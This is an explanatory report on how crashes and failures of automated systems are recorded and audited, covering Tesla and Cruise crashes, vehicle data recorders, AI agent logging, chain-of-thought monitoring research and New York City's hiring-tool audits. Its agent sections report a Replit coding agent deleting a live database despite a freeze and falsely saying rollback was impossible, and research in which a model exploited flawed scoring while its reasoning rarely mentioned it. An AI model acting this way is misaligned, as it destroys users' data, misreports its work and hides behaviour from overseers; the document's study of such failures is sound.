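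In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and ordered it to pay $243 million in compensatory and punitive damages. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, calling the dispute over the data irrelevant. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, as did a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber (2026), which objects to the punitive damages and the product liability theory behind the verdict. The Chamber lists the case as pending, so the appeals court could still reduce or cancel the award.

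The case depended partly on luck, since the police had kept the computers for five years. More often, an insurer writes off a wrecked car and disposes of it. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises Tesla owners to have their insurer hold the car until they know what happened. Keeping the car may no longer be enough. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened its controls and he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

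### Cruise: a full recording and an incomplete report

Regulators have more power than a family to demand records, but they can still receive a misleading summary. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi started to pull over to the kerb and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

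Cruise had video of the whole event. In meetings the next day, its staff tried to play the video for officials but did not tell them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the full video, and that Cruise's staff had decided to rely on the video to show what happened. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators. It did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive them.

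Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It later admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a further $500,000.

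The omission hid the most useful safety lesson. The taxi had little time to react before the first impact, which followed a human driver's collision, but the dragging happened because the automated system moved the taxi after it had stopped. Any official who watched the complete video could have seen this without understanding the software. If a rule required companies to hand over the original recording within a fixed time, officials would depend less on what company staff choose to mention.

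### What recording rules require

Uber recorded so much data in Tempe because it was developing the system. Carmakers selling finished vehicles have less reason to store everything, so the legal minimum for recording matters more. The first international rule of this kind is UN Regulation 157, which countries in the UN's vehicle forum adopted in 2020. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. The regulation at first limited these systems to 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

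Cars with such a system must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). It records when the system switches on or off, and whether the driver used a button, the steering wheel or the pedals to switch it off. It also records when the system asks the driver to take over and why, when an emergency manoeuvre starts and ends, when the car detects a collision, and when a serious failure occurs. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and investigators must be able to identify the software version. The data must survive a severe crash and be readable through a standard connector.

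This mainly records whether the person or the system was driving. It does not include camera images, how the software classified objects or the paths it predicted for them. A separate event data recorder, which UN Regulation 160 covers, stores speed, braking and similar measurements for about five seconds before a crash, but it does not store what the software detected either.

In the Tempe crash, a DSSAD would have recorded that the system was switched on about 19 minutes before the crash, that the operator overrode it with the steering wheel and that a collision followed. The last two entries would probably have had the same timestamp, because the events were only 0.02 seconds apart. The entries would be in the correct order, but an investigator with no other data could conclude that a human was in control when the car hit Herzberg. The record would not include the changing classifications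 or the discarded tracking history, so nobody could have found the design fault from it.

Under Regulation 157, access to the data also depends on national and regional law. A standard connector would have made the Key Largo investigator's visit to a Tesla service centre less necessary, but it would not have produced the snapshot, which contains the kinds of data that a DSSAD omits. The EU AI Act's general logging duties do little to fill this gap, because the Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle law.

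The UN vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver, and on a parallel text for countries such as the United States that use a different system of vehicle approval. The drafts keep the requirement for a data recorder and add duties that resemble an audit. A manufacturer would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough), show that it manages safety properly, and monitor and report on its vehicles in use. UN regulations adopted in June usually take effect early the next year, so in December 2026 Regulation 157 remains the working standard for the cars it covers.

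### An "ethical black box" for robots

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a much fuller recorder for every robot and autonomous system. The name refers to an aircraft's flight recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state. They argued that this record would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. Developers of software agents face a similar choice about how much to record.

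The Tempe investigation supports most of this argument. Investigators used internal data to determine why the car failed to brake, which they could not have done from camera footage alone. The data did not show why the software misclassified Herzberg, and recording more of a neural network's internal activity would help only if someone could interpret it. A full recorder also creates privacy problems that a DSSAD mostly avoids. It would store images of passengers and passers-by, and in a home or a care facility it could record people in private moments.

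Aviation also has independent investigators who collect and read the flight recorders themselves. Few other kinds of machine have investigators like this. If a care robot knocked over a resident, the manufacturer might well be the only organisation able to read the robot's recorder, as Tesla was with the car's recorder for most of the five years after the crash in Key Largo.

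## AI agents: records of actions and written reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools. A chatbot can answer a question about a refund, but an agent can also look up the invoice, issue the refund and email the customer. When an agent makes a serious mistake, investigators need a record of its actions. Agents also generate plain-language accounts of what they did and why, but these accounts left out or misstated important facts in one well-known failure and in controlled experiments.

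### Why agents are hard to trace

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the situation so far, then chooses a tool and its inputs. Software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written for organisations that use agents, that a mistake in one step can spread through the later ones. In its example, an invented inventory figure leads to orders for far too much or too little stock. An investigator checking a loan score has one set of inputs and one output to examine, but may have to examine every step of a 20-step agent task. If each of those steps independently goes right 99% of the time, the whole task goes right only about 82% of the time.

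Language models usually generate text partly at random, so an agent may take different steps when given the same request again. Uber's engineers could replay the Tempe crash from recorded data, but rerunning an agent may not reproduce its failure, and the database it changed may have changed again by then. The log therefore has to store the model's original output.

Several companies may also be involved in one action. A business might use one supplier's model on a second supplier's platform, with tools from a third. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, point out that one AI system's output often becomes another's input, and that different inputs can lead to the same output. An investigator who has only the final output cannot trace it to a unique source.

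If two employees and three agents share a password, the database records a single account and nobody can tell which of the five deleted a file. IMDA adds that most login systems assume one individual per account, which works poorly for agents that act for several people or start other agents.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. On 18 July, he posted that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called this unacceptable.

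The agent then misreported what Lemkin could recover. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), it told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out.

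The public facts of the case have quite different origins:

| Statement | Origin | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted live data | Lemkin's posts and the agent's messages | Masad confirmed it for Replit |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Lemkin's posts | Masad acknowledged the complaint about the freeze |
| The data covered about 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies | The agent's messages | News reports repeated the figures |
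| A rollback was impossible | The agent's messages | False, because the rollback worked |
| The agent "panicked" | The agent's reply to later questions | None |

The Register and Fortune (2025) relied on posts, screenshots and statements, and neither cites a system log. The successful rollback and Masad's confirmation come closest to system evidence, since Replit could inspect its own servers. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a post-mortem to determine what had happened.

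The agent's claim that it panicked is the weakest piece of evidence. When asked why it did something, a model generates a plausible answer from the conversation so far, with no stored record of its earlier internal computations to consult. People who apologise often write that they panicked, so a model trained on human writing could produce the phrase whatever caused the deletion. Lemkin had other reasons to doubt the agent, which he had already accused of covering up bugs with made-up data and reports. He told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged its account.

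Replit could fix the main fault without knowing why the model issued the command. The freeze was only a written instruction, so the agent could still change live data. Replit later set up a separate database for development, which SaaStr wrote would have prevented the loss entirely. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. IMDA likewise advises organisations to block a forbidden tool in software rather than instruct the model not to use it.

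### A log entry an investigator can use

Suppose an agent at an online shop handles refunds. A usable entry for one action might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Refund agent 7, acting for the customer service team | Which agent acted, and for whom? |
| Authority | May refund up to €500 per order until 18:00 | Was it allowed to do this? |
| Model version | Exact versions of the model and of its instructions | Which system produced the action? |
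| Input | The customer's email and the order record | What information did the model have? |
| Tool call | Refund €480 on order 4417 | What exactly did it try to do? |
| Result | The payment system's reply: €480 paid, with a reference number | What actually happened? |
| Approval | A supervisor approved it at 14:02, four seconds after the request | Who agreed, and how carefully? |

Each entry also needs a time and a sequence number. The identity should belong to only one agent, and IMDA wants it tied to a supervising agent, person or department accountable for it. IMDA also advises organisations to record each delegation and prevent people from giving an agent more authority than they have themselves.

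The recorded result has to come from the payment system, not from the agent's description of it. The same kind of record would have shown whether the Replit agent attempted a rollback. If it made no attempt, its message was untested. If it tried and received an error message, the fault might have been in the rollback tool. The log entry would not explain why the model produced a false message, but Lemkin would have known at once not to rely on it.

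Blocked actions are worth recording too. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. The company checks every action the agent attempts against limits that the human resources director sets before each monthly run, and logs the ones it blocks. An agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its limits may be faulty or under attack, even if every payment that went through was correct.

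### Making tampering detectable

A log is poor evidence if the people it might embarrass can edit it. One common safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same value. For each new entry, the logging software calculates a hash from that entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

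A toy version with numbers shows the effect. Suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The chain starts from 0, and someone later changes the second entry from 45 to 46:

| Original entry | Original hash | Entry after tampering | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 45 | 13 | 46 | 14 |
| 30 | 29 | 30 | 60 |

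The third entry is unchanged, but its hash no longer matches the stored value of 29. Anyone who recalculates the chain can see that the mismatch begins at the second entry. With this toy function, a forger could easily find a second text with the same hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

An administrator who controls the whole log could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To guard against this, the organisation can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party, such as an auditor, whose copy will not match a rewritten chain. The outside copy also reveals whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log that existed when the auditor received the hash, but it cannot restore them. A hash chain also does not show that an entry was true when it was written. If the agent had falsely written "rollback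 impossible" in the result field, the chain would have preserved that entry.

### Whether written reasoning explains an action

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An agent's log can include this text, which often gives a reason for each tool call. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the output.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of models' written reasoning. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another placed the answer in the question's hidden data. When adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned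 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

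Suppose, for example, that an agent uses a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 1,000 tasks. Its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 25 of those 100 tasks and never mentions a shortcut it did not use. An auditor who reads the reasoning catches those 25 cases, but the agent also used the shortcut in 75 of the other 975 tasks. When the reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut, the auditor's estimate of the chance that the agent used one therefore falls only slightly, from 10% to 7.7%.

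The rates may not apply to current models, since both models in the first experiment date from early 2025. The hint test is also demanding, because a model can follow a hint without working anything out in writing, which is harder to do with a complicated plan. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 follow-up by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, examined the more practical question of whether a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. Monitors with access to the reasoning did better than those with access only to actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Most of the models tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

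These findings are compatible, because reasoning can leave out much and still help a monitor if it sometimes reveals what the actions alone would not. But the researchers also warned that different training methods could make reasoning less revealing, so an organisation would have to repeat the test when it changes models. A model that recognises a test may also reason differently in the test than in use.

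Written reasoning is therefore most useful for suggesting possible causes of an agent's mistakes. IMDA reports that Google and three Singapore government bodies tested a web-browsing agent by having it fill in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. In its written reasoning, it sometimes treated the details as relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to include everything it had received. Developers could respond with more specific instructions, then measure how often the agent still made the mistake. A lower rate would be the real evidence that they had found the cause.

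If the reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, an investigator can look for it in the tool calls, but the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that the agent didn't take one. An agent's later answers to questions about its actions deserve even less weight than its reasoning. Reasoning that a model writes before an action is at least part of the text from which it generates that action, whereas the Replit agent's message about panicking came after the deletion and cannot have influenced it.

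### Purolea: documents that nobody checked

Text from an agent can also mislead when an organisation treats it as proof that someone has done the work. In October 2025, FDA investigators inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. FDA's warning letter of 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), records that the company used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records, which set out how to make each product.

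The company had not checked that these documents were accurate and complied with the rules, which the agency cited as a violation in itself. The company had also distributed drugs without process validation, the testing that shows a manufacturing process works reliably. When the investigators raised this, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had "never told" it.

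AI was one of many problems the investigators found. The building had insects and filth, and the company had released drugs without testing them for harmful microbes. The letter does not show that an AI-written document caused any of these other problems. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

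The FDA did not object to the use of AI itself or ask how the model had arrived at its text. If Purolea resumes production, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces for this work. This review corresponds to the approval field in a log, but a name in that field would not have been enough. The reviewer would have needed to know the manufacturing rules well enough to notice that a step was missing, because a record of the agent's output would not have shown the omission.

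### Singapore's framework and the cost of keeping logs

Singapore has gone further than most governments in setting out how organisations should supervise agents. It launched its framework on 22 January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. IMDA published an expanded version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

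The framework has four parts: limiting the risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls and informing users. How much freedom an agent should have depends partly on how severe its errors could be and whether anyone can reverse them. Dayos, a software company, applied this to its internal IT requests. Its agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

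In its 2020 framework for AI in general, Singapore treated traceability as a resource-intensive extra for particular situations. The 2026 framework lists logging and monitoring among the usual components of an agent. In it, IMDA suggests logging an agent's reasoning so that users can "evaluate and verify" it, but elsewhere warns that such reasoning may not be a faithful explanation. Both pieces of advice make sense if users check the reasoning against the tool calls and results, but the framework doesn't state this.

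There is little evidence that the framework's controls work, because its case studies are mostly short descriptions of companies' own practices. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but the case study gives no error rate for the requests its agent handles alone.

Logs can also expose sensitive data. The refund entry above contains a customer's email, which might mention an illness or a bank account. IMDA warns that agents that share information with each other are more likely to log sensitive data by accident. A hash chain makes this data harder to remove, because deleting the email would break the chain. The shop could instead store the email separately and log only its hash, calculated with a secret random value. It could then delete the email and the random value and still verify the chain, but it would lose the evidence of what the agent read. Terminal 3 avoids part of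 the problem by giving its payroll agent reference codes instead of names, salaries and account numbers, so those details cannot leak from the agent's messages.

The volume of entries is a harder problem. Stability Solutions, another company in the framework, runs 26 agents around the clock. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would generate 224,640 entries a day. A person reading for seven hours at 30 seconds per entry would read 840, or about 0.4% of them. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same imbalance in software development, where AI produces work faster than people can review it.

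Sampling helps find common errors but easily misses rare ones. Dayos has a reviewer audit a selection of the requests its agent handles alone. If the agent got one request in 500 wrong and the reviewer checked 100 at random, the chance of finding any mistakes would be about 18%. IMDA therefore advises organisations to concentrate on high-risk actions, such as payments and database changes, and to set automatic alerts for events such as unauthorised access attempts. An alert on any command that deletes live data would have been simple to write before July 2025, but it would have saved Lemkin's database only if the software had also held the command until a person approved it.

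If people have to approve everything an agent does, they receive hundreds of requests and soon stop reading them, just as logs go unread. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything without looking, or that the agent is usually right. To find out which, the organisation has to check the results of a sample of approved actions, which again requires someone with the time and knowledge to do it.

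## Hiring tools: New York City's compulsory bias audits

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have had to obtain an independent audit of certain hiring tools every year and publish the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no government had required this of commercial algorithms before. The audit only compares how often a tool selects people from different groups, so the auditor does not need to know how the tool works. But few employers have published audits, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the rest are breaking the law or exempt from it.

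### Which tools the law covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or recommend job applicants or employees up for promotion, but only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

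Suppose two retailers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first weights the score at 60% and work experience at 40%, so it needs an audit. The second weights the score at 40%, experience at 40% and education at 20%. It needs no audit because the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion, even though the same model scores the same kind of applicant.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, according to its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for making sure it happens.

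The employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, if one is available. Under DCWP's rule, an employer can refuse the request unless another law requires an accommodation, though DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this provision as a right to opt out.

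### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

For example, suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply for a job:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.67 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants further review. But an employer with a ratio of 0.67 may be able to show that its criteria are relevant to the job, and one with a ratio of 0.85 can still lose a discrimination case.

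Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, whether 0.8 or any other figure. DCWP confirms in its FAQ that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, so an employer could publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. Federal, state and city anti-discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Many tools produce a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The scoring rate can miss a large disparity among the top scores. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of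 0.25.

### What the ratio misses

An impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job (its validity). Selecting candidates by lottery would produce ratios close to 1.00 in a large enough sample. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview tool's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the tool was equally wrong about everyone, its impact ratios would still be close to 1.00.

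The ratio is also unreliable for small groups. If the tool had selected 4 of 20 people from one group and 6 of 20 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but a gap of two people could easily be due to chance. In one of DCWP's worked examples, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90.

DCWP therefore lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but a group's share of the data is not a very good guide to how reliable its ratio is. In another of DCWP's examples, there are 168 applicants, so a group of four is above 2% and must be included. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a precise estimate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios on these grounds, mostly for indigenous groups.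 Employers still have to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The auditor counts them but leaves them out of the ratios, and DCWP does not allow auditors to infer the missing details. In DCWP's first example, this excludes 250 of 2,821 people, or about 9%, and the rule sets no limit on how many can be excluded. If people who expect discrimination are more likely to leave the question blank, the audit will exclude many of the people it is meant to protect.

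The law requires audits to cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a case brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) on behalf of more than 200 applicants. The EEOC alleged that the company had screened out women over 55 and men over 60, which the company denied, according to Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Breaks New Ground by Settling First-Ever AI Discrimination Lawsuit* (2023). An audit that met only New York's legal minimum would not compare older applicants with younger ones or reveal that an interview tool gave low scores to people who stammer. Auditors may test for more, but employers have little reason to pay for it.

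The choice of data can hide problems too. Several employers can pool their records for one audit, and the combined results may not show that one employer did poorly. An employer without enough records can use test data. DCWP requires an explanation of where the test data came from but has set no other standards for them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements, data reliability and the choice of groups among the law's weak points. They work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits, so they are not opposed to auditing itself.

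### How many employers published audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
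| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send by email.

The students may have missed some audits. They clicked through an average of 19 pages per employer looking for one, and only 31% of the documents they took for audits were audits. The city has no central register of audits. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* finding five companies' results, although Wright and colleagues had already found 14 employers' audits by early August. An applicant looking for one employer's audit is unlikely to search more successfully than these researchers did.

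The audits that employers published looked very good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had published a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but took it down before the students began their search. It is more likely that employers are hiding bad results than that almost every tool on the market does well, though none of this evidence proves it.

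### Null compliance

Wright and colleagues call the situation of the other 373 employers "null compliance". An outsider finds no audit but cannot call this a breach, because nothing public shows whether the law applies. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that its tool influences hiring decisions too little for the law to cover it. It might be waiting for an auditor, have posted its audit somewhere hard to find, or have an audit that it prefers not to publish. It might also never have heard of the law. The term describes what the public knows, and the employer may be complying fully.

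This makes a compliance rate impossible to calculate. If 20 of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city were using covered tools, the 14 audits would mean 70% had published one. If 200 were, the figure would be 7%. The researchers sent the employers a survey, and 23 of the 26 that completed it said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

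To reduce the uncertainty, Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer claimed to give it. Both retailers in the earlier example would be covered. Wright and colleagues would also have employers file audits in a standard format in one public place. A broad definition would bring in some tools that barely affect decisions, and small employers would bear part of that burden. But it is much easier to check whether a company uses a ranking program than how its managers weigh the ranking.

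### The Comptroller's review

As a regulator, DCWP can ask questions that students cannot. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported that DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's information line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also have to know that a tool was used before they can complain about it, and employers that break the notice rule don't tell them.

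DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. When the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help. Because both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, they could not show how many employers that published nothing were breaking the law.

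DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because a complaints line that misdirects three in four calls would produce little evidence either way. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, check that audits are renewed every year and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to research why complaints are so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

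This may now be changing. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, chose Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead DCWP. The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

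Law firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in predicting tougher enforcement, and hiring audits compete with the department's other work. The new administration began with hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). But a department with its own analysts could at least compare job advertisements, vendors' client lists and published audits without waiting for a complaint.

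### Independence, access and consequences

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) argues that audits create accountability only when a regulator, court or civic group understands the information they produce and acts on it. How useful that information is depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods, and on policies that secure them.

New York did most to secure auditors' independence. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders tend not to trust internal audits and rarely see the results. Local Law 144 addresses both problems, but the employer or the vendor still hires the auditor. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found companies and the outside auditors they hired had reported false data, but could not determine whether anything similar happens in New York.

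Calculating an impact ratio requires less access than most audits, because the auditor needs only the number of applicants and selections in each group. An auditor would need much more from the vendor, possibly including the model's internals, to find out why a tool selects fewer women or whether its scores predict good work. The city regulates the employer, which usually rents the tool and may not have this information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

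The law's weakest part is its consequences, because they can favour employers that publish nothing. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 gives evidence to any rejected applicant who wants to sue. An employer that publishes nothing risks a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and argue that a federal case could cost much more. The iTutorGroup settlement was smaller than that maximum, so the size of the penalty may not be the main problem. Employers had little reason to expect to pay it.

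The EEOC is no longer expected to bring cases over hiring technology that unintentionally disadvantages a group, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although applicants can still sue. The EEOC's withdrawal gives employers slightly less reason to hide a bad ratio, but it also leaves one fewer body that might act on it.

New York City requires bias audits but does not penalize the disparities they measure. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, but it requires no audit and so has no routine way of discovering discrimination. It has also postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts there may consider an employer's testing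 for bias in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test.

Defenders of the New York law can point to effects that a count of published audits misses. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* stresses that the law makes employers account for how their systems treat real job seekers. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure results and ask whether they need the tool. Some employers say they have stopped using such tools in the city. This reduces algorithmic bias but not necessarily discrimination, since the people who read the CVs instead may be more biased and nobody has to audit them.

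Wright and colleagues suggest adding a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. This would answer the complaint that a tool can fail badly and stay in use, but on its own it could make null compliance worse. An employer whose tool had an impact ratio of 0.78 could avoid the minimum by cutting the weight of the tool's score from 60% to 40%, and would then no longer have to publish an audit. The city would need to close that exemption before it set a minimum.

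## Large language models: developers' reports and outside testing

An auditor in New York can check a hiring tool by counting whom it selects. A large language model has no single outcome to count, because people use the same model to write code, discuss symptoms and run agents. Its developer therefore publishes a system card, a long report on many separate tests, and outside organisations run their own tests. Most evidence about these models' safety comes from testing. Tests measure common failures well but are poor at ruling out rare ones, and they are less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested.

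### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages that developers would release with each model. It would cover the model's intended and unsuitable uses, its data and its accuracy. They also wanted separate accuracy figures for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. One of their sample cards gave a smile detector's error rates by age and gender. Duke University's one-page label for its sepsis model followed the same idea.

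A system card also covers the filters and other safeguards around a model, and it is much longer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long. It has chapters on health advice, invented facts and attempts to get round the safeguards, and includes results from two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Developers also revise their cards. Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and two days later corrected one description of a test result and figures that named the wrong model.

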